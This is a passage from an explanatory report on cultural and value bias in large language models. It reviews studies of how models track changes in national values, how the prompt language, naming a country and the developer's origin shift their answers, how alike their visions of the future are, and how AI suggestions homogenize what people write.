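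The evidence from six countries doesn't settle the matter. Indonesia and Zimbabwe had only three surveys each, so a single unusual survey could produce an apparent reversal. Daryani and colleagues resampled respondents to allow for chance in who was interviewed, and counted a bend only if a second measure of values also showed one, which led them to drop Vietnam. Neither check would catch every problem with how a survey was carried out. The researchers could not classify the shape of the paths of another 20 countries, including China, Nigeria and the United States.

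### An assumed march or a poor memory for dates

These errors could come from an assumption that every society moves towards modern values. They could also come from gaps in the training data, if models have learned roughly what a country is like but not when it changed or whether it ever changed back.

The results do not fit well with the idea that models expect rapid modernization everywhere. A model that expected this should exaggerate change, but all four models understated it in the ten countries that had changed most clearly. It should also describe countries as having changed beyond their latest survey, since most of those surveys date from 2017 to 2020 and the models are from 2026. When the prompt named no year, the latest survey was the closest match to a model's answers for only 36% to 58% of the countries that had changed, depending on the model. On average, the closest survey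 was 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest one. The measure partly creates this lag, because there is no later survey for the answers to match, but the lag gives no sign that models overestimate change.

A weaker version of this assumption fits the results better. A model that moved every country 0.15 towards modern values over the two decades, whatever happened there, would capture half the change in a country that moved 0.30 and overstate the change by half in one that moved 0.10. It would give no information about when change happened, and it would miss every reversal. Qwen's results resemble this pattern, and GPT-5.5's do to a lesser extent.

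A lack of information about dates could explain the short paths and the missed reversals too. But it doesn't by itself explain why models moved more than four-fifths of countries in the right direction, when random movement would be right about half the time. The models must have some information about change, either a general trend that they apply everywhere or limited information about each country's history. Gemini's timing signal suggests that it has at least some country-specific information.

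The experiment did not include a prompt that names a year but no country, which would help separate these explanations. If a model's answers for "a population of adults in 2020" were more secular and more self-expressive than its answers for "a population of adults in 2000", the difference would show the trend it applies when given no other information. Researchers could then subtract that trend from its answers about India or Zimbabwe and see what was left. It would also help to ask a model to recount a country's recent history before it estimates the answers because, as Daryani and colleagues acknowledge, a model may hold information that mentioning the year alone does not bring out.

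The survey's eighth round is under way in several countries, according to the University of the Philippines' *Researchers develop a method for creating maps that show how national cultures* (2026). The new data will allow a stricter test, because researchers could record models' predictions before the results appear. A model that assumes all societies change in the same direction would predict movement towards self-expression even in countries that turn out to have moved the other way.

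### Whether the world's values are converging

Most societies in the 40-country sample changed in the same direction, at least on the map's two axes, so expecting a common direction is not necessarily a mistake. *Cultures and Persons*, a review of research on cultural differences, reports a similar result for emancipative values, which stress personal freedom and tolerance. These values rose in almost every nation studied, fastest in knowledge economies and slowest in traditional ones.

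Societies can change in the same direction without becoming more alike. If one country scores 0.1 on some value and another scores 0.5, and both rise by 0.2, the gap between them stays at 0.4. If the second rises by 0.4 instead, the gap grows to 0.6. Inglehart expected something like the first case. *Is modernization widening cultural differences?* (Talhelm, 2026) explains that he thought economic development pushes societies in a "common direction" but along "parallel trajectories".

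The surveys look more like the second case. Talhelm draws on a 2024 study by Jackson and Medvedev, who examined 40 questions about values that the WVS had asked since 1981. By 2022 the variation between countries had grown by 28% across all the questions, and by 42% on whether children should learn obedience. The pattern remained when they compared only countries in the same survey rounds. Rich Western countries had diverged from the rest of the world, while neighbouring countries had grown more alike. But in a fixed group of 33 countries, differences were no larger in the 2010s than in the 2000s, so much of the divergence happened before the period in which Daryani and colleagues tested the models.

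*Are the World's National Cultures Becoming More Similar?* (Kaasa and Minkov, 2020) compared 18 countries and found that they generally shifted between the 1990s and the 2010s towards traits typical of rich, individualist societies, though by different amounts. The countries could still have grown further apart if those that already had more of these traits shifted fastest. *Cultural Churn*, a study of 71 countries from 1989 to 2022, found that countries do change at different speeds. Some changed as much within several years as separate nations differ from each other, while others stayed virtually the same.

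Some countries have also moved in opposite directions. Hong Kong and Canada grew richer at a similar pace after 2000, but the share of people who thought it important to teach children responsibility rose from about 19% to 52% in Hong Kong and fell by six percentage points in Canada. Responsibility is not among the map's indicators, so the 40-country study could not have shown whether models' answers reflect these changes.

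Talhelm suggests that modernization sometimes gives people the means to act on values they already hold. His main example is China, where output per person rose from about $100 to $10,000 between 1982 and 2020. Provinces that historically grew rice, which requires neighbours to share water and labour, tend to be more collectivist than those that grew wheat. The correlation between rice farming and signs of collectivism, such as three generations living together, rose from 0.18 to 0.38 over those years. If wealth erased such differences, the correlation should have fallen. But China has only about thirty provinces, so the rise could be due to chance, and the example is better evidence that the difference survived modernization than that it grew.

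In the lecture *Modernisation, Cultural Change and the Persistence of Traditional Values*, Inglehart, the map's co-author, rejects the idea of a single straight path. He calls it "too simple" to imagine history as a train that leaves agrarian society and ends at industrial society. Yet he places Sweden a little further along than Spain and calls it "a really progressive, good society". A model trained on such texts could easily learn this ranking along with the findings.

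The same evidence supports some predictions about individual countries much better than others. Only two of the 40 countries, Nigeria and Zimbabwe, are in sub-Saharan Africa. On the seven questions where countries diverged most, including those on divorce, abortion and homosexuality, average answers became more permissive in Europe and the Americas but hardly changed in Africa and Asia. If a model predicted that attitudes in Malawi would become more tolerant as incomes rise, it would be applying a trend that has been much weaker in Africa than in the West. The surveys provide no support for predicting that Malawians will eventually think like Swedes.

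## What changes with the language, the country named and the developer

In the 40-country study, naming a country removed more than half of each model's error, so a prompt can at least partly shift a model's default. But few users ask a model to forecast survey results. A Malawian official is more likely to type her question in Chewa, mention that she works in Lilongwe, or choose a chatbot made outside the United States. Each of these might change the goals in the answer, or only the wording and examples.

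### Asking in another language

In *AI fluency hides a persistent Western bias*, Barkin (2026) argues that changing the language does not change the values in a model's answers. Barkin, an American anthropologist who has studied Indonesia for more than 30 years, questioned ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in English and Indonesian. When he asked about education, using the Indonesian word *pendidikan*, the answers centred on individual development, autonomy, critical thinking and preparation for work. They largely left out ethical discipline, which Indonesian schooling has long emphasized.

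His other main example is *malu*, which dictionaries often translate as "shame". Anthropologists describe it as an awareness of one's place among other people, which a young person might feel after speaking out of turn in front of elders. The chatbots mentioned this social side when asked to define the word. But when Barkin used it in a scenario without asking for a definition, all three treated it as a private emotion. One reply recommended self-reflection and building confidence.

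Barkin calls this "epistemological persistence", meaning that a model's assumptions about people and good outcomes stay the same when the language changes. The phrase comes from his article in the *International Review of Modern Sociology*, which his employer, the University of Puget Sound, summarizes in similar terms. Neither his press account nor the university's summary gives the number of prompts, the model versions or the rules for judging answers, so readers can't tell how often the pattern appeared. He began the work soon after ChatGPT's release, so some of the answers may come from models that companies have since replaced.

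The education example also needs a local benchmark. Indonesia's 2003 education law lists faith, noble character, creativity and independence among the aims of schooling. An answer about autonomy and jobs therefore overlaps with Indonesia's own aims but leaves some of them out.

The *malu* example shows that the chatbots had the relevant knowledge but did not use it unprompted. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues found the same thing more generally in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*. Models often gave English-centred answers in other languages, but gave local answers when the prompt stated the cultural context.

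The language a model writes in changes some of its political answers. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from five countries on 14 topics in 16 languages. For each topic in each language, every model wrote ten passages in favour of a position, ten against it and ten neutral ones. A classifier trained on the passages for and against then placed the neutral passages on a line between the two sides. Their average position is the model's neutral point for that topic in that language.

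Language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation in neutral points, topic for 26% and choice of model for 12%. On AI regulation, neutral points differed about three times as much between languages as between models. Language mattered most on democracy and gender, and least on renewable energy.

No language leaned the same way on every topic. Two languages that were far apart on one topic could be close together on another, or their positions could be reversed. Amayuelas and colleagues also compared the shifts between languages with measures of the speakers' cultural values and with a division of the world into civilizations, and neither matched better than chance.

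Part of the pattern may come from the translations. All 11 models received the same short phrases, which Claude Opus 4.7 had translated from English, so a slightly loaded phrase in Greek would have affected them all. The systematic variation was also only 12% of the total. The other 88% was between passages written by the same model, in the same language and on the same topic. The prompts for those passages differed in genre and angle as well as wording, but one reply is still a poor basis for judging a language.

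These results are compatible with Barkin's. Suppose a model's arguments for and against a policy both appeal to individual rights, in Indonesian as in English. Its neutral passages could still move towards one side without mentioning duty or harmony. Amayuelas and colleagues would record a shift, because they measure a model's position between its own arguments for each side, but Barkin would still find the same assumptions in all the passages.

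### When the language of reasoning changes a decision

Barkin also makes a stronger claim, that models do their core reasoning in English and then translate the result. *Rethinking Indic AI from a Lens of Cultural Heritage Preservation* (2026) cites evidence that multilingual models trained mostly on English use English internally as a pivot between other languages. An experiment on crisis decisions suggests that this can't be the whole explanation.

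In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a fictional country on the last move of a ten-round contest. The country had nuclear weapons, its opponent had none, and a launch guaranteed victory. The prompt did not mention civilians or morality. Each model played 30 times in each of four languages, in three situations.

When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. In an even contest, the rate fell from 93% in English to 17% in Japanese. When launching was the only way to win, switching to Japanese made little difference. The two other Claude models also launched less often in Japanese, as did Gemini Pro 3.1 when the country was already winning. The other five models launched in most runs in every language, and no less often in Japanese.

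Touchent then set the language of the prompt separately from the language Sonnet had to write its reasoning in. The table shows how often Sonnet launched when it was already winning.

| | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt in English | 93% | 37% |
| Prompt in Japanese | 80% | 7% |

The language of reasoning had the larger effect. If a model did all its work in English and then translated the result, changing the language of its written reasoning should have mattered less. The instruction to reason at length also raised the rate by itself, from 40% to 93% for an English prompt.

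Sonnet's Japanese reasoning often referred to moral costs and lost lives, which Touchent links to Japan's memory of the atomic bombings. The French results make that explanation less convincing, because Sonnet's French reasoning contained moral words even more often, and Sonnet never launched in French when it was already winning. Gemini Pro, by contrast, launched every time in French. The effect of each language seems to depend on the model, which fits the absence of any fixed lean in *Clash of Languages*.

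Nobody appears to have run the same test on ideas of progress. A researcher could easily ask a model in Indonesian what schools are for, have it reason in Indonesian in half the runs and in English in the other half, and compare how often the answers mention moral character.

### Naming a country

Wedgwood and colleagues compared the effect of language with the effect of naming a country. They asked their WVS questions in 13 language-country groups, such as Arabic in Jordan and English in Kenya. One prompt used the local language and named no country. The others added a sentence in that language: "I am from Jordan", "Answer as if you are from Jordan", or "How do you think someone from Jordan would answer?"

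The table shows how much closer each prompt brought the model's answers to those of real respondents, compared with its plain answers in English. The plain answers were between 0.31 and 0.37 from the respondents' answers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Local language only | User's country | Role-play | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | +0.007 | +0.031 | +0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | +0.018 | +0.019 | +0.019 |
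| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.012 | +0.038 | +0.059 | +0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | +0.020 | +0.034 |

Changing the language moved the answers by 0.11 to 0.14 on average, but rarely towards the views of the people who speak it. Asking for a forecast narrowed the gap with public opinion most for three of the four models, and it closed about a fifth of the gap for GPT-5.4 and Gemini. The improvement is somewhat larger than a fifth suggests, because a single reply can never exactly match a divided public. Gemini gave no usable answer to about a fifth of the forecast questions, many of them in Arabic.

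An ordinary user is most likely to write "I am from Jordan", but that sentence helped little. Whether it should have helped more is debatable, because a Jordanian who asks for a model's view may not want it to repeat her compatriots' opinions.

The forecasts improved most on questions where countries differ in well-known ways, above all religion. Forecasts about trust in institutions were poor, and GPT-5.4 was also wrong about some attitudes to technology. It predicted that Argentinians and Colombians would be slightly more optimistic about science and technology than the world average, but they are less optimistic. It made the opposite mistake about Moroccans.

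Naming a country can also make a model's answers less accurate. When Tao and colleagues told GPT-4 and its successors which country to answer for, the answers moved closer to the real ones for 71% to 81% of countries, depending on the model, but not for the rest.

### Steering a model from the inside

People who can run a model on their own computers can also try to steer its cultural values. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* describes tests on three small open models, with Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam as the target countries. In one scenario based on the Inglehart–Welzel map's indicators, a company considers replacing religious holidays with days off that staff choose.

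A model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers fed each model the same dilemma with a traditional and then a secular choice attached, subtracted one set of numbers from the other, and averaged the differences over many dilemmas. The result, v, is a direction inside the model that corresponds roughly to "more secular". While the model answers a new dilemma, they add a multiple of it to the internal numbers h:

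h′ = h + αv

A larger α pushes the models harder, up to a limit, and a negative α pushes them towards tradition. The method moved the models along the intended axis, but for each unit of that movement they also moved 0.72 to 0.81 units along the other axis. Adding a written description of the country reduced this to between 0.53 and 0.74 units.

Steering a model on one axis tends to modernize it on both, much as modernization theory would predict. This makes it hard to represent a society that is secular but puts security ahead of self-expression. The models may have learned the link from real people, since countries' positions on the two axes are correlated at 0.47. Steering also lowered one model's score on a general knowledge test by almost eight percentage points.

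Written descriptions alone worked better when they contained more detail. "You are a person living in Vietnam" had less effect than a profile of Vietnamese values, although neither affected the Llama model significantly. The researchers take this as a sign that the models already have the relevant knowledge. But they wrote the profiles from average answers to the World Values Survey, which also supplied the targets, so the models could have followed the profile rather than drawn on their own knowledge.

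### One average for a whole country

Those profiles also show how an average can misdescribe a country. For each question, the researchers calculated the national mean and used the answer closest to it. Suppose half of a country's people rate the importance of God at 1 out of 10 and the other half at 10. The mean is 5.5, so the profile would describe someone who considers God moderately important, although nobody in the country gave that answer.

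Choosing the most common answer instead hides minority views. If 60% of a country's people put growth ahead of the environment, a model that always answers "growth" will guess individuals' answers as accurately as possible, but it will never represent the other 40%. An official who used it to predict public reaction to a new mine would find no objections in its answers.

A model can also reach the right answer for a bad reason. When Durmus and colleagues told a model to answer as people in China or Russia would, its answers became most similar to those of people there. But they warned that this did not show a nuanced understanding of either country, and some of the model's explanations relied on stereotypes. Multiple-choice scores don't measure the quality of explanations, which would make up most of an essay on what Malawi should aim for.

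### Chinese, European and American models

Barkin regards Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen as the main exception to the American pattern. He reports that when asked about a disagreement at work, they tend to advise silence or indirect phrasing, while Western models recommend raising it directly and in private.

Qwen and DeepSeek differ from each other in broader tests of values. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) scores models on the cultural dimensions devised by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede. Qwen's answers were close to Chinese values on every dimension. DeepSeek's answers showed a low acceptance of hierarchy, similar to those of the American models, perhaps because its developers had international users in mind.

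A developer's country matters more when the subject is a government. *Geopolitical alignment* (2026) gave models economic and security policies and changed only who endorsed them. GPT-5's average approval was 80.5 out of 100 when the United States endorsed a policy, 78.6 for the European Union, 66.6 for China and 63.2 for Russia. Claude and Gemini also marked down policies with Chinese or Russian backing. DeepSeek, the only non-Western model tested, was the one clear exception. These scores are relevant to pictures of progress because they show that a model's approval of a plan can depend on which government backs it.

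Even on geopolitical disputes, a model's country of origin does not reliably predict its stance. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), the French model Mistral and the Chinese model DeepSeek both supported China's construction of artificial islands and Russia's claim to the Kuril Islands, which Japan disputes. Several models changed their stance on some topics when the researchers reworded the question.

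Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, asked four models to judge rival national accounts of historical events. Russia's GigaChat-Max chose the American account in 64% of its answers about Soviet-American disputes. It chose the American account in 71% of answers about US-Chinese disputes, but in only 14% when the prompt stated which country held which view.

Some of what looks like a Chinese outlook may be compliance with Chinese political restrictions. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) covers models that describe images. On politically sensitive images, Chinese models echoed the state's framing in 18.4% of trials, while the only two models from elsewhere did so in 5.9%. On harmless images, the figures were 3.5% and 0.4%. The Chinese models' rate rose from 7.1% in English to 18.7% in Chinese,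 and the other two models' rate also rose in Chinese.

*Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) supports the same conclusion. DeepSeek's moral judgements differed most from those of four American models for Mandarin prompts about institutions, in scenarios close to corruption and governance. The researchers attribute this to content moderation. They also conclude that post-training moves every model's Mandarin answers, including DeepSeek's, towards a Western moral baseline.

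*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) cites studies in which Chinese models favour centralized government and Western models favour liberal democracy. It also cites a study in which 96.3% of models fall in the left-libertarian quarter of a political test. These findings may be compatible, since models could agree on most social questions and still differ over the Chinese state.

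Few studies compare how models from different countries treat growth and technology. Chupilkin measured how much weight models give to growth, but tested only American ones. *Greener Than Humans?* found no clear link between a model's origin and its environmental attitudes, and the 11 models in *Clash of Languages* differed little on AI regulation. None of these studies tested whether Chinese models recommend directed credit or a planning ministry more readily than American ones, which is where a difference seems most likely.

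### Models built for a region

Several developers have built models for languages that the large companies serve poorly. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), SEA-LION and SeaLLM both appeared in December 2023, cover languages such as Burmese, Khmer and Thai, and were built partly to move away from WEIRD assumptions. SEA-LION comes from AI Singapore, a national programme, but SeaLLM comes from the research arm of Alibaba, a Chinese company. Barkin objects that regional models such as SEA-LION add local vocabulary and information to American models without changing their underlying logic.

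Wedgwood and colleagues tested three regional models, each on its home country: Jais (United Arab Emirates), YandexGPT (Russia) and Airavata (India). The table shows how much closer the forecast prompt brought each model's answers to those of local respondents.

| Language | Regional model | Its gain | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Jais | −0.022 | +0.114 | +0.121 |
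| Russian | YandexGPT | +0.010 | +0.081 | +0.064 |
| Hindi | Airavata | +0.031 | +0.093 | +0.108 |

These results can't show that regional models represent their regions worse, because each gain is measured from the model's own plain answer in English. If Jais already answered much as Jordanians and Egyptians do, it would have little room to improve, and its low score would be a sign of success. Knowing how far each model's plain English answers were from those of people in the region would settle the question. The regional models Jais and YandexGPT are also much smaller than Qwen, with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) each, compared with Qwen's 235 billion.

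Training on a local language doesn't guarantee local knowledge either. In *No Shortcuts to Culture* (2026), SeaLLM and the Indonesian model Merak, both trained on Indonesian, answered most types of question about Indonesian culture less accurately in Indonesian than in English. None of these comparisons includes a model built in Africa.

### Who has to know to ask

The default changes too easily to be a fixed belief. When Salnikov and colleagues told four models to answer as a Chinese patriot, each chose China's account of its disputes with the United States at least 93% of the time. Such a blunt instruction tests whether a model follows instructions more than what it values, but the result shows that a default does little to limit what a model can write. The user's job can also change a model's answers to environmental questions.

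In the survey tests, writing in one's own language and mentioning one's country changed the answers little. Asking for a forecast about a named population changed them more, but it is a less natural request. The friend whose experience prompted Barkin's research had asked ChatGPT in Indonesian about a family dispute. It advised him, in fluent Indonesian, to put his own preferences first, and he noticed that the advice didn't fit. Users can notice that the local alternative is missing only if they already know it.

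Naming a country also specifies a population but not a picture of progress. A Malawian who wants advice based on *umunthu* or post-growth economics has to name that too. An official who asks for a forecast of what Malawians would say learns what is popular, but she has to ask separately for advice about what Malawi should do and what would work.

Researchers could test whether a model's values change in its advice as well as in its survey answers by asking it in several languages how a country should develop, with and without naming the user's country. They would translate the answers into one language, remove place names and local terms, and have people from each country guess which answers were meant for them. If they guessed no better than chance, only the wording would have changed.

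## What models describe as a good future, and how alike the answers are

An open request such as "Describe a good city in 2100" should reveal more of a model's default picture of progress than a multiple-choice survey can. A survey limits the model to a few answers, and a request for advice usually names a problem. The open request doesn't specify whether the city has grown richer, who governs it or whether anyone there prays, so the model has to supply those details.

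No study appears to have repeatedly asked current models to describe a utopia or a national vision and compared their answers with what people in several countries wrote. The closest work consists of a 2023 test of one-sentence scenarios about Europe, a handful of generated images, and much larger studies of how similar models' answers are on other subjects.

### Futures in words and pictures

In *Investigating the Perception of the Future in GPT-3, -3.5 and GPT-4*, Kozachek (2023) tested whether models could write the short scenarios that planners use. She collected 1,080 scenarios about Europe from the reports of public institutions, then had each model write 1,080 more on twelve themes, such as education and ecology. Forty-two experts could not tell the human-made scenarios from the models' scenarios, and rated the human-made ones the least human-like.

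The models barely distinguished 2030 from 2040 or 2050. On ecology, GPT-3.5 repeated one sentence about renewable hydrogen word for word for all three years, and GPT-4 changed little more than the phrasing. GPT-4's scenarios contained 2,261 different words, compared with 4,002 in the human set, though they were only about 14% shorter. But the models had learned from or been shown scenarios from official European reports, so we can't tell from this test what they would have written unaided. All three models are also long out of date.

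Generated images show what a model changes when it moves a scene into the future. *Aspirational Affordances of AI* (Fazelpour and Magnani, 2025) describes asking ChatGPT's image generator for Iranian girls in front of their school in 2040. The pictures added holographic tablets, drones and green buildings, but the girls still wore headscarves. In one case, the software expanded the short request into a description of hijabs with interactive displays. The pictures did not reflect the hopes of the Iranian schoolgirls who had recently joined mass protests against compulsory hijab.

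Fazelpour and Magnani call this an informal test and do not claim to know the cause. The headscarf may simply be the software's marker for "Iranian", and the prompt asked for a future, not a good one. Still, the images show new machines in an unchanged society, which doesn't seem to fit modernization theory's prediction that values become more secular as technology advances.

A model's default output can leave out things the model has learned, as images of the present show. In *AI's Blind Spots*, Beneduce, Luca and Lepri (2025) generated 150 street views for each American state and state capital, and 150 more for a prompt that specified only "USA". Images of neighbouring states often looked alike, so the two image models had learned some geography. But the "USA" images mostly showed big cities and left out deserts, small towns and farmland.

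### Rewilded Britain without residents

Rewilding means restoring land by letting natural processes take over, often with the return of lost species. In *Digital nature in the AI era*, Wartmann and Cary (2026) examined 4,667 images from the websites and Instagram accounts of nine British rewilding organizations and compared them with images from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and DeepAI.

Both sources favoured scenic views and appealing animals. Carcasses, scrub and other untidy signs of recovery were largely missing, and so were people who live on the land. When people appeared in the organizations' pictures, they were mostly land managers, volunteers and scientists at work, schoolchildren on outings, or visitors in outdoor gear.

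For the comparison, each chatbot produced one image of Scotland and one of England, eight images in total. These are enough to show that the chatbots reproduced a familiar style, but too few to show how often they would. Wartmann and Cary acknowledge that more specific prompts might have produced different landscapes.

The study provides even less evidence about culture. All the prompts were in English and concerned Britain, so the chatbots may have accurately summarized how British organizations present rewilding. The word "rewilding" already suggests fewer people. A follower of buen vivir would expect a healthy forest to have a community living with it, but the researchers did not ask for a healthy forest or a forest in Ecuador. Asking for "a healthy landscape" in Scotland, Malawi and Ecuador would be a better test. If the chatbots drew the same empty valley each time with only the animals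 changed, they would be applying one picture everywhere.

The Leverhulme Centre for Nature Recovery at Oxford warns that such images could become training data and lock the style into later models. That is plausible, but nobody has measured it in this case. A more immediate risk for planners is that generated street scenes can omit local cultural markers, as *The urban right to AI* (2026) points out. This matters when a city presents the scenes as plausible futures without residents' approval.

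### How researchers measure sameness

With thousands of answers, researchers need a number for how alike two texts are. They usually run each text through an embedding model, which turns it into a long list of numbers so that texts on related subjects get similar lists. They then calculate the cosine similarity of the two lists, a and b:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and the bottom multiplies their lengths as vectors. For the lists (4, 3) and (5, 0), the top is 20 and the bottom is 5 × 5 = 25, so the score is 0.8. The score is 1 when the lists point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

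The average similarity between pairs of answers from one model shows how much the model repeats itself. The average across different models shows how much variety a user would gain by switching, and the average across different people shows how much agreement the question itself produces.

The best-known study is *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). It collected 50 answers from every model to each of 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, and gives detailed results for 25 models. For 79% of the requests, a model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from Alibaba's Qwen family wrote an identical motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

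Jiang and colleagues had no human answers to the same requests. Their baseline was the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which scored between 0.1 and 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that almost any sensible pair of answers to one question would be more similar than that. They reanalysed responses from 43 of the original models and found that answers expressing different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. This higher baseline does not explain all of the similarity, because the original pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas.

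They also re-examined the study's main example, a request for a metaphor about time. In 750 new answers from 15 models, 80.5% compared time to a river. The answers are very concentrated, but people have made this comparison since antiquity, and without human answers we can't tell whether models use it more often than people do. Time also produced some of the least varied answers among the twelve topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

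In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) compared models' answers with people's. They ran 23 open models on 390 prompts, in 13 languages, that volunteers had already answered, usually three people per prompt. The three studies used the same embedding model, so their figures can be compared, though the prompts differed.

| Pairs of answers | Similarity | Source |
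|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | about 0.11 | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Same prompt, different people | 0.657 | Davey and colleagues |
| Same prompt, models' answers with different ideas | 0.70 to 0.72 | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Same prompt, different models | 0.750 | Davey and colleagues |
| Same prompt, same model | 0.857 | Davey and colleagues |

Different models' answers were therefore more alike than different people's, by 0.093. The study covered 13 languages, none of them African, and the gap appeared in all but Basque, where people's answers were more alike than the models'. Some of the smallest models wrote incoherent Basque, which may have made the models' answers look more varied. The models' answers were about four times as long as people's. Cutting every answer to 500 characters hardly changed how much more alike one model's repeated answers were than people's, but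 the researchers did not report that check for pairs of different models.

### What the similarity scores miss

An embedding mainly captures a text's subject. Suppose one essay credits growth with ending poverty and another blames it for ruining the climate. They share a subject and much of their vocabulary, so they could score as similar even though they present opposite pictures of progress.

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had people rate how similar pairs of answers were in meaning. These ratings had a correlation of only 0.42 with embedding scores, and 0.61 with scores from matching the answers sentence by sentence.

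The researchers then applied 25 measures to 18 models, including light versions of Gemini and GPT-5.4. To put the measures on one scale, they compared the average distance between answers from different models with the distance within one model and the distance between randomly chosen answers:

N = (D_random − D_different) / (D_random − D_same)

N is 1 if switching models adds no variety and 0 if different models' answers to one prompt are as far apart as random answers. With embeddings, the distance was 0.895 between random answers, 0.176 between different models' answers to the same prompt, and 0.101 between one model's answers to the same prompt, so N = (0.895 − 0.176) ÷ (0.895 − 0.101) = 0.91. Sentence matching gave 0.81, but a measure of shared word sequences gave only 0.34, because the models said similar things in different words. For questions about progress, content matters more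 than wording, so the lower score is little reassurance that the answers are diverse.

Qiu and colleagues also compared models released between 2024 and 2026. Answers from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly. Answers from different models became less alike on 14 of 21, although their overall subject matter converged. If this holds for questions about the future, asking the same chatbot again is becoming less useful, and asking a different one may vary the details more than the main idea.

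Rewording the request can reduce repetition. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to avoid the obvious metaphor or to write as a startling poet, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of classifiable answers. The number of different ideas did not rise significantly. The models could already produce the alternatives, just as they could already name the US states that they gave only when asked for a list.

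None of these studies reports separate results for visions of a good society. Their findings suggest that models' visions would probably be more alike than people's, but can't show what those visions would have in common.

### Shared visions of the future

When a model describes a good future, it may be repeating what the science and technology scholars Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim call a sociotechnical imaginary. They defined these as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people expect to reach through science and technology. Malawi's long-term plan is an example, because the government adopted it, published it and planned around it.

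Jasanoff and Kim introduced the idea in 2009 by comparing nuclear power in two countries. American officials presented the state as a responsible regulator that could contain a dangerous technology, while South Korean officials presented nuclear power as a means of national development. Both countries built reactors, but for different reasons and with different expectations of the state. A model that described "a nuclear-powered future" without specifying those reasons or expectations would leave out most of the difference between the two countries' views.

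Companies also produce imaginaries. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares *The Intelligence Age*, by OpenAI's head Sam Altman, with *Machines of Loving Grace*, by Anthropic's head Dario Amodei. Barkett argues that, despite their different styles, both essays present advanced AI as the next stage of history and their authors' kind of firm as necessary to it. People in poor countries appear in the essays as beneficiaries of this future rather than as people who shape it. Barkett's close reading of two texts does not show that either company's models repeat its leader's vision. An easy check would be to ask the models about the future of technology without naming a company.

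Surveys provide little evidence about which futures people in different countries want from AI. In the broadest recent survey on culture, *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI*, van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues (2026), mostly at Google, asked 5,629 people in 13 countries how AI should depict their cultures. They did not ask what a good future would contain.

Asked which three parts of identity matter most to their culture, 48% of people chose religion or tradition, more than chose anything else. Other priorities varied widely by country. Among Italians, 60% chose education and 12% chose ethnicity or tribe, while 11% of Indonesians chose education and 70% of Nigerians chose ethnicity or tribe. If a model describes a future city with excellent schools and no visible tradition, that city might therefore seem more complete to people in Milan than to people in Lagos.

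Adding temples and festivals to the picture would be a risky remedy. In every country, more than a fifth of respondents said that AI should never depict some aspects of their culture, and people named religion and tradition as sensitive. Some people may prefer that a model ask what belongs in their future, or leave religion and tradition to them.

### Effects on what people write and think

Similar answers matter more if they change the people who read them. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024), 60 Indians and 58 Americans wrote in English about a favourite food, a celebrity and a festival, and wrote an email asking for leave. About half received suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed.

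Suggestions raised the average similarity between Indian and American essays on the same topic from 0.48 to 0.54, a little under half of the typical spread in scores (Cohen's d = 0.44). To find which group moved more towards the other, the researchers compared assisted writers from each country with unassisted writers from the other. Suggestions moved Indians towards Americans' natural style (d = 0.22) more than they moved Americans towards Indians' (d = 0.12).

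A simple classifier could identify the writer's country in 90.6% of unassisted essays and 83.5% of assisted ones. For the leave emails, which contained no national dishes or festivals, its accuracy fell from 82.9% without assistance to 60% with it, not far above guessing. In the essays, Indians who wrote about Diwali without help described worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while those who had help more often mentioned family gatherings and joy.

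The direction of the effect is less certain than its existence. Both differences are small, and the significance tests treated thousands of pairs of essays as independent even though the essays came from 118 people. The suggestions also supplied about half of the Indians' text and two-fifths of the Americans'. Essays that contain text from the same source will resemble each other even if neither writer has changed their mind.

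Agarwal and colleagues did not measure whether anyone's views had changed, but they cite a 2023 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues that did. About 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society, some of them with an assistant set to argue one side. In a survey afterwards, those who had used the assistant leaned towards its side. This is the closest evidence, because whether a technology has made society better is a question about progress. But the researchers had deliberately made the assistant one-sided, and they did not test whether the change lasted.

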